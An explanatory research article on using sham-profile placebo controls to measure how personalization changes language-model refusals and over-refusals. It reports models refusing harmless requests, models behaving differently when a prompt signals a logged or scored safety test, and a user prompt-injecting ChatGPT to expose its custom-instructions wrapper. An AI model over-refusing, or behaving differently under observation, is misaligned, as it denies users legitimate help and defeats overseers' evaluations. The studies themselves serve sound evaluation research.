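# Placebo controls for measuring how personalization changes AI refusals

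## What a personalized prompt adds besides facts about the user

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, refuse some requests. Developers train them to refuse when an answer could help someone cause harm, but the models sometimes refuse harmless requests too. Many chatbots also personalize their replies by storing information about a user and using it in later conversations. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether personalization makes models refuse more or fewer requests.

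Early results differ. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found that a few sentences of self-description generally led models to refuse more often. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave models memories from a user's everyday conversations and found that the models answered harmful requests more often than they did without the memories.

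A change in refusals might come from the facts about the user. It might also come from the length, tone or position of the added text, or from the sentence that introduces it. A placebo control can separate these causes. The researcher replaces the real profile with an invented one of the same form, whose facts are unrelated to the request, and measures how much of the change remains.

### The parts of a model's input

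A chat model produces each reply from what it learned in training and from its prompt, the text it receives. According to OpenAI's description for developers, a program sends the model a list of messages that make up a conversation, and the model returns a response. Each message has a role that marks its origin. OpenAI (2024) listed five roles: the company itself, the application developer, the user, the assistant and the tools that the assistant calls. If two instructions conflict, the roles determine which has priority, under a framework that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command.

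The input usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company or the developer. The Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. These instructions often cover refusals. For example, the prompt reproduced in English on Anthropic's Russian-language page *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) has a section on refusals and tells the model to decline only where help would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". The user's request comes at the end of the input. Between the system prompt and the request, there may be earlier turns of the conversation and a profile block, which is any text about the user, such as a biography, stored memories or custom instructions. The headings and instructions around a profile block are its wrapper.

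Some products put the same profile text into every conversation. ChatGPT applies a user's custom instructions to all chats, with a limit of 1,500 or 5,000 characters depending on the plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Claude's account-wide instructions work much like this, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes. Anthropic's older memory system, which the company has been replacing, writes a summary of past chats, updates it every 24 hours and supplies it as context to each new standalone conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

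Other profile text varies with the request. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the system selects what is relevant and does not search a user's history for every response. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now compiles this memory from many conversations. Gemini also determines whether a user's instructions, past chats or app data could help with an answer, and then treats them as "additional context", according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. So a user's profile block may change from one question to the next, and the user may not have written any of it.

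All these products personalize by adding text to the input. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", as with custom instructions. OpenAI advises developers who want a similar effect in their own applications to use a system message.

The companies' help pages do not give the exact position of this text or the wording of the wrapper. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for its current models, but only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Researchers imitating a deployed product therefore have to guess part of the format.

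One example of a real wrapper dates from July 2023, when OpenAI launched custom instructions and a user got ChatGPT to reveal how the feature worked. Willison published the result in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. In the wrapper, OpenAI described the profile as information the user had provided, told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and instructed it to quietly consider how closely the request was related to the profile. OpenAI may well have dropped this wording since, but a wrapper like this contains its own instructions, which could change a reply regardless of the facts that follow.

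Custom instructions can include directions on how to respond as well as facts about the user. At launch, OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* noted that the model can refuse or ignore instructions that would lead to replies against the company's usage policies. A refusal may therefore be a response to the profile block rather than to the request.

### Refusal, over-refusal and attack success rate

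The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines under a given condition. Yildirim measured it on AgentHarm, a set of 176 multi-step tasks for AI agents (models that can act through tools such as a search engine). A second language model checked all the messages the agent wrote during a task, because an agent may call a tool or two before it refuses, and marked the task as refused if any message contained a refusal.

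Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. In the study by Guo and colleagues, an automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise uncritically, followed the instruction and gave details that someone could act on.

A model can accept a harmful request and then carry it out badly, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. In Yildirim's figures for prompts with no profile, GPT 5-mini refused 44.3% of the harmful tasks, but its average harm score, which grades how fully an agent carries out a task from 0 to 100%, was only 16.0%. A large share of the tasks it did not refuse must have ended in failure or partial success. A study of refusals should therefore count them directly rather than infer them from harmful answers.

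A study should also test both harmful and harmless requests. If it used only harmful ones, any rise in refusals would look like a gain in safety, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. If it used only harmless ones, a model that never refused would look best. Researchers usually want to know whether a profile makes the model better at telling the two apart or just more cautious or more lenient overall, which requires both sets. Without a profile, most of the models that Yildirim tested refused almost none of the harmless tasks and between 35.2% and 94.3% of the harmful ones. With a biography in the prompt, refusals tended to rise on both, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. The basic comparison by Guo and colleagues uses only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

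If a model never refuses harmless requests, a profile can only raise the refusal rate, and an experiment would miss any effect that lowers it. The harmless set therefore needs some requests that sound dangerous enough that the model occasionally refuses them.

### What a profile block changes

Suppose that a user asks "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" This is a sensible safety question, but a cautious model might take it for an attempt to make a toxic gas. Now suppose that a researcher places an invented profile before it, in the wrapper that Yildirim used:

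> About me: I teach chemistry at a secondary school. I have two daughters and an old, very spoiled dog. I like short answers, and I really appreciate your patience with me! Here is what I want you to do:

At least seven things are now different. The table counts words for convenience, but models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the token counts would be somewhat higher.

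| Feature | Request alone | Request with the profile block | How it might affect a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 words | 46 words | The request is a small part of what the user sends |
| Distance from the system instructions to the request | None | 39 words | The rules about refusing are further away |
| Wrapper | None | "About me:" and "Here is what I want you to do:" | The second phrase is a direct call to act |
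| Voice | Impersonal | First person | The prompt reads as a personal message |
| Warmth | Neutral | Thanks and an exclamation mark | A friendly message may draw a more obliging reply |
| Sign of a real person | Could be an automated test | Someone with a job, a family and a dog | The model may show more trust, or more care |
| Facts about the user | None | A chemistry teacher with children | The user has an ordinary reason to ask |

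The last column lists possible mechanisms, some of which may have no effect in a given model. But the final row may not be the only one that matters, since refusals generally rose in Yildirim's study even though the biography mentioned only ordinary details such as an office job, films and occasional travel.

Only seven of the 39 added words, the sentence about teaching chemistry, are clearly relevant to the question. The mention of daughters might be relevant too, since a parent has good reason to worry about what is under the sink, but it would be irrelevant to a request for help with a spreadsheet. Because a fact's relevance depends on the request, a profile can be neutral only for a particular request.

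Comparing the refusal rate for the request alone (the no-context baseline) with the rate for the request plus the profile can't show which feature caused a difference, because adding the profile changes every row of the table at once. A lower refusal rate with the profile would fit equally well with the model giving chemistry teachers more leeway, responding to thanks, or responding to being told what to do. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the combined change more precise.

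The switches in commercial products have the same limitation. Google says Gemini users can regenerate a personalized reply without personalization, and OpenAI has published pairs of ChatGPT replies with and without memory. Such pairs show the combined effect of everything memory changes. ChatGPT's switch poses another problem for refusal studies. OpenAI states that turning memory off does not disable limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. Some requests in a refusal study could well fall into that category, so a chat with memory off may not be a true no-context baseline.

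A better baseline can remove part of the problem. Guo and colleagues used the same prompt template in both conditions, including the framing of the model as a personalized assistant, and left out only the information about the user from the baseline. This controls for the template, but the personalized condition still had three retrieved memories that the baseline lacked, so the prompt's length, its tone and the signs of a real person changed along with the facts.

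### The placebo comparison

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A patient who gets a new drug also sees a doctor, swallows a pill and expects to feel better, and any of these may affect how the patient feels afterwards. A comparison with untreated patients cannot separate these effects from the drug's. Placebo-controlled trials therefore give the comparison group a pill that looks the same but lacks the active ingredient, on the same schedule and from the same staff. Because the two treatments differ only in that ingredient, a difference between the groups that is too large for chance suggests that the ingredient caused it.

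A sham profile is the counterpart of the dummy pill. It matches the real profile in length, format and tone, but its facts have no bearing on the request. For the question about cleaners, the user could teach geography instead of chemistry and have two brothers instead of two daughters, while the wrapper, the dog and the thanks would stay the same. The analogy concerns the design of the experiment and does not require a model to have expectations as a patient does. It is imperfect because a chemist can verify that a pill lacks the drug, but researchers cannot tell just by reading a sentence that it will not affect a model's behaviour, so they have to test their sham profiles.

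With a sham profile there are three refusal rates to compare, and three differences between them:

- The **context effect** is the refusal rate with the sham profile minus the refusal rate of the no-context baseline. It is the part of the change that comes with having a profile of this form at all.
- The **content effect** is the refusal rate with the real profile minus the refusal rate with the sham. It is what remains for the facts about the user after the control.
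- The **total effect** is the refusal rate with the real profile minus the no-context baseline, and it equals the sum of the other two.

The context effect and the content effect can go in opposite directions. A profile might make a model more cautious just by being present, while the user's profession makes it less cautious by about the same amount. The total effect would then be close to zero, and researchers who used only a no-context baseline would report that personalization makes no difference.

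Which of the three matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether its memory feature will lead to more refusals needs the total effect, because its users are affected by everything the feature adds to the prompt. Someone who suspects that a model treats teachers differently from other people, or people with an illness differently from healthy people, needs the content effect.

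## How added text changes refusals when it says nothing about the user

Several studies have varied the length, format or framing of a prompt without adding facts about the user, and refusal rates changed, in some models by tens of percentage points. Researchers therefore can't assume that the context effect is close to zero and compare a real profile only with the bare request, without a sham profile. Most of these studies had other aims, and the text they added doesn't look much like a user profile, so they are better evidence that a context effect can occur than of how large it would be in a personalized chatbot.

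### Length and format

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of harmless padding before or after the tasks in AgentHarm, the benchmark Yildirim also used. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia and textbook passages on the general subject of the task, or descriptions of other tasks. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that a failure was more likely to come from the padding than from a lack of skill.

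With random tokens added after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. The paper reports this fall inconsistently, as a drop to about 10% at 200,000 tokens in the abstract and a drop by half in the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more as the input approached its maximum length.

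Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training could have triggered GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. The model's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so the padding was disrupting its work in general. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so it was no more useful to someone with a harmful task. The researchers also used commercial interfaces, which may apply their own safety filters.

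Most profile blocks are far shorter than this padding. ChatGPT's custom instructions, at their 5,000-character limit, come to a little over 1,000 tokens of English. Refusals began to shift only after about 5,000 tokens of padding in Grok 4 Fast and at least 10,000 in GPT-4.1-nano. A long chat history could easily reach that range, but a short biography would not.

Length can also produce refusals of harmless questions. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models an invented reference book about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, cut to different lengths, and asked them about its contents. Some questions had a false premise, such as one that asked whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the book gave 412 thousand. A refusal here means the model neither corrected the false premise nor accepted it. The table gives the share of false-premise questions each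 model refused, by the approximate length of the book in tokens.

| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

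Claude Haiku refused none of the questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000, while Qwen 35B's refusal rate rose only from 3.8% to 15.4%. Each figure is based on only 20 questions, which Eliav asked three times in each of four formats. Because the questions differed between lengths, Eliav also asked another 20 that stayed the same at every length, and refusals rose on those too. The models seldom agreed with the false premise, although Eliav cites work finding that long conversations can make smaller models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

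The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result may not carry over to user profiles. The models had to find the answer in the book, which was harder when the book was longer. A user profile normally adds text that the model does not have to search.

The four formats presented the same facts as headings and bullet points, plain text without them, continuous prose, or tables. At the greatest lengths, Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often when the book was in bullet points or prose than when it was in plain text or tables. Claude Haiku and Qwen 27B showed the reverse pattern at shorter lengths. A list of stored memories and a written biography could therefore have different context effects even if they contained the same facts.

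### Instructions that frame the request

Like wrappers, system prompts can frame a request, and researchers have varied them more often. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that accept audio. Its clips combine spoken requests that sound harmful with background sounds that make them innocent, such as the noise of an emergency response. Refusing such a clip is an over-refusal, and under the standard set-up the models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the clips.

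The researchers then compared three system prompts. The helpfulness prompt told the model to answer "directly and briefly". The scrutiny prompt told it to understand the request carefully before answering, and the safety prompt told it to follow strict ethical guidelines and refuse anything that would violate them. Over-refusal was highest with the safety prompt, reaching 100% in some cases. Compared with the helpfulness prompt, the scrutiny prompt made some models refuse more, had little effect on others, and reduced refusals in certain categories of clip. MiMo-Audio changed little across the three prompts.

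An instruction to refuse predictably leads to refusals. The scrutiny prompt is more relevant to placebo controls because it contains no rule about harm and is about as mild as the instructions in ChatGPT's 2023 wrapper. If an instruction to read carefully can raise refusals in one model and lower them in another, a wrapper could too.

Yang and colleagues tested a longer instruction, which told the model to describe the background sounds, work out the most plausible intent and only then answer. It reduced over-refusal in all three models they tried it on, with GPT-Audio's rate falling from 43.0% to 18.0% and Gemini-3's from 31.2% to 5.2%. The instruction also included the possibility that the setting made the request "clearly benign", so its wording favoured answering. None of these prompts contained information about the user.

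An older experiment also found that some models are much more sensitive to system prompts than others. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested two models under 12 system prompt conditions: no prompt, an empty prompt and several worded prompts. The attack success rate for Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across the conditions. For Qwen 7B, the average was 76.7% and the standard deviation was only 5.9 points. The researchers had already disabled most of the refusal behaviour in both models, so these figures should not be used to estimate how often ordinary chatbots refuse.

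### Wording compared with model, task and persona

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how much several factors contribute to false refusal, their term for over-refusal. They tested 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 15 personas, three tasks and nine paraphrases of the prompt. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness and rating its offensiveness. The personas specified gender, race, religion or disability and appeared inside the question, which asked, for example, how a Muslim person would label the text. Running every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers paired each text with ten random combinations of persona and wording.

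Model choice affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.4% of prompts and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Averaged over all models, the refusal rate was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the logic task. Across the two more sensitive tasks, the average refusal rate ranged from 4.2% when the persona was an able-bodied person to 14.7% when it was a Black person.

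This ranking averages over models that behaved very differently, so it can hide how much wording affected some of them. The nine paraphrases combined three ways of asking the question with three response formats, one of which left the form of the answer open. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the open-ended prompts but only 17.3% of all prompts, and Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% and 13.2%. Since each format made up about a third of the prompts, nearly all the refusals by these two models must have come from the open-ended ones.

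The paper lists the two Llama 2 models as examples of the same trend, but its figures for them show the opposite. Llama2-13B refused 74.3% of open-ended prompts, compared with 87.4% overall, and Llama2-7B refused 60.9%, compared with 76.5%. Averaging across models partly cancels out opposite shifts like these, so a researcher who studies a single model can't assume that wording will have the smallest effect.

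Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also compared prompts with and without a persona. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised refusals by 17.3 points in Qwen1.5-32B and by 14.1 in Llama3-8B. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from mentioning any person at all, because the prompts without a persona left out the whole phrase. The differences between personas are easier to interpret, since those prompts vary by only a few words. But the personas describe someone else judging a text, not the user. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and several of them refused almost nothing on any task.

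### Why such text might change refusals

The added text could dilute the instructions that come before it, so that the model gives less weight to a rule about refusing and refuses less often. Hadeliya and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing padding before the task with padding after it. In both models they tested this way, padding after the task degraded performance faster, perhaps because the model then had to connect the task with its own actions across a long gap. But they compared how well the agents carried out harmful tasks, not how often they refused, and they didn't vary the distance between the request and a rule about refusing. Models also learn much of their refusal behaviour in training, and that part doesn't depend on a passage in the prompt that could be diluted. Dilution wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused more, either.

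Instructions may also conflict with one another, such as when a wrapper tells the model to act and a rule tells it to refuse. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked the five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, such as a required closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. Between 59% and 94% of the essays followed every rule when there were 10, but at most 2% did when there were 80. Much of that drop could occur even if the rules didn't interfere with each other. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 10 about 60% of the time and all 80 less than 2% of the time.

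Eliav found a clearer effect of position. After the 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. None of the rules concerned refusing, so the experiment doesn't show whether competing instructions change refusals.

A third possibility is that added text changes the prompt's register, meaning its tone and style. None of these studies varied only the warmth of written text, but Yang and colleagues ran a comparable test with speech, keeping the words and background sounds the same while changing the speaker's emotion, speed and gender. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of clips in a neutral voice and 44.5% in a happy one, while Gemini-2.5 refused 65.8% and 68.5%. Faster speech raised refusals in Gemini-2.5 and lowered them in MiMo-V2-Omni. Differences of a few points may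 be partly due to chance, and the researchers found no consistent pattern across models.

Finally, the added text may affect whether the model treats the prompt as a test or as a message from a real user. This mechanism has the most direct evidence, although the experiments added signs of a test rather than signs of a real user. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Every prompt opened with "You are a helpful AI assistant." In the baseline condition, the request came next. In the other four conditions, a short note came before the request. The table shows how each note changed the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over models and languages.

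| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The conversation is a scored safety test, stated as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| The conversation is a scored safety test, stated in a sentence | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The plain logging note works much like a placebo for the safety-team note. A researcher who had compared the safety-team note only with the baseline would have attributed the full 7.1-point increase on harmful requests to the mention of review. The plain note accounts for 2.5 of those points, which leaves 4.6 for the review (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7). The increase from the plain note to the safety-team note appeared in all 24 combinations of model and language. The plain note isn't a perfect placebo,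 because being logged may itself affect a model's behaviour. The safety-team note also mentioned compliance with usage policies, so it may have worked partly as a reminder of the rules.

The last two rows of the table compare the same information written as a sentence and as a configuration tag. The sentence raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.8 points more than the tag did, which is further evidence that format alone can affect refusals.

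In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) used the reasoning a model writes before its answer to identify the situation it had inferred. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 harmful requests that had drawn the most remarks about being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it suggested that the user was testing its capabilities, and 79.8% when it suggested a test of its safety. This is a correlation, and a more alarming request could easily produce both more remarks about safety tests and more refusals.

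To test for causation, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about a test into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between two sentences that mentioned different kinds of test. But the paper's results section and discussion contradict each other on which kind increased refusals, so the experiment supports only the claim that such a sentence can affect compliance.

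Other evidence is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, and its compliance with harmful requests changed. But Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on its behaviour.

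The generic biographies in Yildirim's study tended to raise refusals. If models refuse more when a prompt looks like a test, the biographies might have lowered refusals instead, because personal details make a prompt look less like a test. Either this effect is weak in those models, or something else about the biographies outweighs it.

Researchers therefore can't assume the direction of the context effect, and a result from one model is a poor guide to another. A wrong assumption could reverse the conclusion about how the facts in a profile affect refusals. Suppose a real profile raises a model's refusal rate by 3 points in total. If a sham would have raised it by 5 points, the facts about the user lowered it by 2, but if a sham would have lowered it by 5, the facts raised it by 8. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to run the sham on the same model, with the same requests and at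 the same length as the real profile.

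## Choosing the comparison conditions

A sham profile divides the total effect into two parts. Dividing it further, for example to find out whether the wrapper or the mention of a person caused the context effect, requires more conditions. The table lists six, from the bare request to the user's own profile. Each row changes one main feature of the row above it.

| Condition | What the model sees | What the difference from the row above isolates |
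|---|---|---|
| No context (N) | The request alone | – |
| Wrapper only (W) | The headings and instructions that normally surround a profile, then the request | The wrapper |
| Filler text (F) | The wrapper around a neutral text as long as the profile, such as a passage about tides | Length, and the distance from the system instructions to the request |
| Sham profile (S) | The wrapper around an invented user whose facts have no bearing on the request | The presence of a person, including the voice and warmth of a profile |
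| Swapped profile (X) | The wrapper around another user's real profile | Real facts, some of which may happen to bear on the request |
| Own profile (O) | The wrapper around the profile of the user who made the request | The match between profile and request |

Building the wrapper-only condition takes more than deleting the user facts from the prompt. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models invent details about their users, used a typical wrapper, which introduced the facts with "Here is what you know about the user from past interactions" and then told the model to use this knowledge. If a researcher deletes only the facts, the model is still instructed to use knowledge it hasn't been given, and it may ask for the missing information instead of answering.

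*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an experiment where models played people seeking help. The placebo condition left out the personality profile and the instruction to act it out, which makes no sense without a profile. This shortened the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters, so the comparison could not separate the effects of the profile, the instruction and the prompt length.

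Researchers can often skip the wrapper-only condition and use the same wrapper in the filler-text condition and all later ones. The difference between the no-context and filler-text conditions then measures the combined effect of the wrapper and the added length, which is enough unless the claim is about the wrapper itself. Filler text may still imply something about the user. For example, a passage about tides under the heading "About me" may suggest that the user likes the sea.

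A swapped profile is easy to obtain because another user has already supplied it. If its facts are irrelevant to the request, it works much like a sham. But unlike a sham, which is designed to be neutral, a swapped profile can be relevant by chance, such as when a question about cleaning products is paired with a pharmacist's profile.

### Adding up the differences

If each letter stands for the refusal rate under that condition, the total effect is the sum of the five steps:

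O − N = (W − N) + (F − W) + (S − F) + (X − S) + (O − X)

The first three brackets add up to the context effect, S − N, and the last two add up to the content effect, O − S. Every intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once, so the sum holds for any rates.

A bracket may not give the effect of its feature in general. F − W measures the effect of length when the text describes nobody. Length might have a different effect in a personal text, and a researcher who added the person first and the length afterwards would then divide the same total differently. The order makes no difference only if each feature adds the same number of points whether or not the others are present.

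Real prompts can violate this condition. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured a form of sycophancy: how often 14 models agreed with users they should have corrected. They wrote 3,298 messages to elicit such agreement, each for a particular invented persona. Some prompts included a one-paragraph profile of that persona, some an unrelated 32,000-token conversation about science, mathematics and coding, and some both. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

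| | No profile | Matched profile |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | +6.97 |
| Unrelated conversation | −1.45 | +2.42 |

Adding both the profile and the conversation raised the rate by 2.42 points. Adding the profile first raised it by 6.97 points, and then adding the conversation lowered it by 4.55. Adding the conversation first lowered it by 1.45 points, and then adding the profile raised it by 3.87. Averaging each one's effect over the two orders gives its Shapley value, which is +5.42 points for the profile and −3.00 for the conversation. These averages don't depend on the order, but neither is the difference between two prompts that anyone tested.

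The conversation came between the profile and the message, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this distance may have weakened the profile's influence. The same amount of text placed before the profile might have weakened it less.

The combined effect of two facts about the same user can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that gave a user's identity, a political opinion, or both. In every case, giving both shifted the models' answers by less than the sum of the separate shifts, even when the opinion was typical of the user's group.

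Some of the dependence comes from the percentage scale, because a refusal rate can't rise above 100% or fall below zero. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests, and two features each multiply the odds of a refusal by four. Either feature alone raises the refusal rate from 50% to 80%, and both together raise it to about 94%. The first feature adds 30 points and the second only 14, although their effects on the odds are independent.

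### When to cross the features

A crossed design tests every combination of two or more features. For length and personal content, it needs four texts: a short neutral one, a long neutral one, a short personal one and a long personal one. The interaction is the effect of personal content in long texts minus its effect in short ones:

(long personal − long neutral) − (short personal − short neutral)

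If the interaction is zero, the order of the steps doesn't matter. The same calculation for the profile and the conversation in the table above gives 3.87 − 6.97, or −3.10 points.

Researchers need a crossed design to separate how many points are due to length from how many are due to the presence of a person, or when length and content vary together among real users. People who use a chatbot heavily may have longer memory blocks and may also mention their health or work more often, so a plain comparison of long and short profiles would mix the two effects. A real profile and a sham of the same length are enough to measure the effect of content at that length, but the result may not hold at other lengths. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the effect of the profile fell by almost half after the long conversation.

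Each feature added to a crossed design doubles the number of combinations, so five features would give 32. Some of these would be impossible, such as a matched profile with no profile. An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. It combines four refusal rates instead of two, so each combination needs about twice as many requests for the same precision.

A side experiment can sometimes replace a full crossing. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, the identity normally appeared in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message, so position could have caused a difference between their effects. Using 30 items, the researchers moved the identity to the user's message for one model and the opinion to the system prompt for another. Both still had a statistically significant effect, although the move may have changed its size.

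### What "user-specific" can mean for a model

A sham profile changes who the user appears to be to the model, whereas a dummy pill in a drug trial doesn't change who the patient is. A model that receives only the prompt has nothing to check the profile against, so if the sham describes a geography teacher with two brothers, the model responds as if the user were that person.

If two users had identical profiles and sent the same request, the model would receive the same input and would be equally likely to refuse. The content effect therefore measures how the stated facts change refusals, whether or not those facts are true. Someone who falsely claims to teach chemistry would be as likely to be refused as a real chemistry teacher with the same profile and request.

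*Less Is Personal* (2026) compares a user's profile with five controls, including one that replaces the user's records with similar records from other people. The paper includes a similar caveat, that these comparisons do not identify a causal effect of user identity.

Changing one fact in a prompt may also change what the model infers about others. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which studies models that simulate people, reports that altering one attribute can also shift choices related to another attribute that the prompt doesn't specify. Replacing "chemistry" with "geography", for example, may also change what the model infers about the teacher's politics or hobbies. The content effect includes the consequences of any such inferences.

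Whether a profile is true can matter if the input contains other evidence about the user, such as earlier messages, a name or details in the request. For example, if the request mentions tomorrow's chemistry lesson and the sham profile describes a geography teacher, the contradiction may make the model more cautious. The measured difference between the real profile and the sham would then include the effect of the contradiction. Test requests should therefore contain no personal details that fit only the real profile.

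A model trained on a user's data can also carry information about that user in its parameters. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. They kept the language model fixed and trained additional components to feed it the history. For users in the training data, accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher with their own history than with a similar user's. For new users, the difference was only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The components may have learned to recognize the users they were trained on, although the study could not rule out a small benefit for new users. The commercial chatbots described earlier add their profile text to the prompt, so the result for new users is the closer comparison.

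### Crossing profiles with requests

A model can respond to how well a profile fits the request even if it can't tell whose profile it has. To measure this, researchers can collect requests that suit each user and pair every profile with every set of requests. The table gives refusal rates from an invented example with two users.

| | Chemistry questions | Medication questions |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 44% | 36% |
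| Chemistry teacher's profile | 22% | 33% |
| Nurse's profile | 37% | 18% |

The refusal rate averages 40% with no profile, 35% with a mismatched profile and 20% with a matched one. A matched profile lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, but a mismatched profile also lowers it by 5, so the match accounts for the other 15.

Each profile and each set of requests appears once in a matched pair and once in a mismatched pair, so differences between the users or between the requests cancel out. If the experiment included only the chemistry teacher, matching would appear to lower the refusal rate by 11 points instead of 15, because the model refuses fewer medication questions than chemistry questions regardless of who asks. If it included only chemistry questions, the 15-point gap between the teacher and the nurse could mean that the model refuses teachers less often than nurses on every subject.

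The five-point difference may not be a context effect, because both invented users have responsible jobs, which might make the model more willing to help them on any subject. To find out how much of the difference comes from merely having a profile, the researcher would have to add a placebo profile.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used mismatched profiles. The matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, while a profile of a different persona barely changed it. The matched profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. Because the researchers had written each message for its persona, the experiment can't separate the effect of the person described from the effect of the fit between that description and the message.

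A mismatched profile can also make results worse than no profile. In one experiment, Romanova and colleagues gave the histories to a language model as ordinary text, without training it. The model sorted 66.2% of articles correctly with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. Accuracy with the user's own history was 7.9 points higher than with a random user's but only 5.5 points higher than with no history, because the random history lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

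The same could happen with refusals. If a model refuses 40% of requests with no profile, 40% with the user's own and 45% with somebody else's, the user's profile has no effect on the refusal rate, but comparing only the two profiles would suggest that it prevents refusals. A study that uses swapped profiles therefore also needs the no-context baseline.

### How different should the swapped profile be?

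Replacing a user's profile with a random user's usually changes the topics as well as the owner. Romanova and colleagues found that, in their trained system, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was 10.1 points. When they replaced the articles with only their category labels, such as politics or sport, the gap was still 8.7 points, 86% of the original. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect the topics a user writes about.

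The gap shrank when the replacement histories were more similar to the original. It fell to 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and to 0.9 with an artificial history that combined other people's articles to match the original's categories and text. There were only three training runs, and the uncertainty interval around the 0.9 included zero under one calculation method and just excluded it under another.

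A refusal study could replace one chemistry teacher's profile with another's. If the refusal rate stays the same, the model is probably responding to the occupation, and the researcher should describe the result as an effect of being a chemistry teacher. If the rate changes, some other detail in the profile matters.

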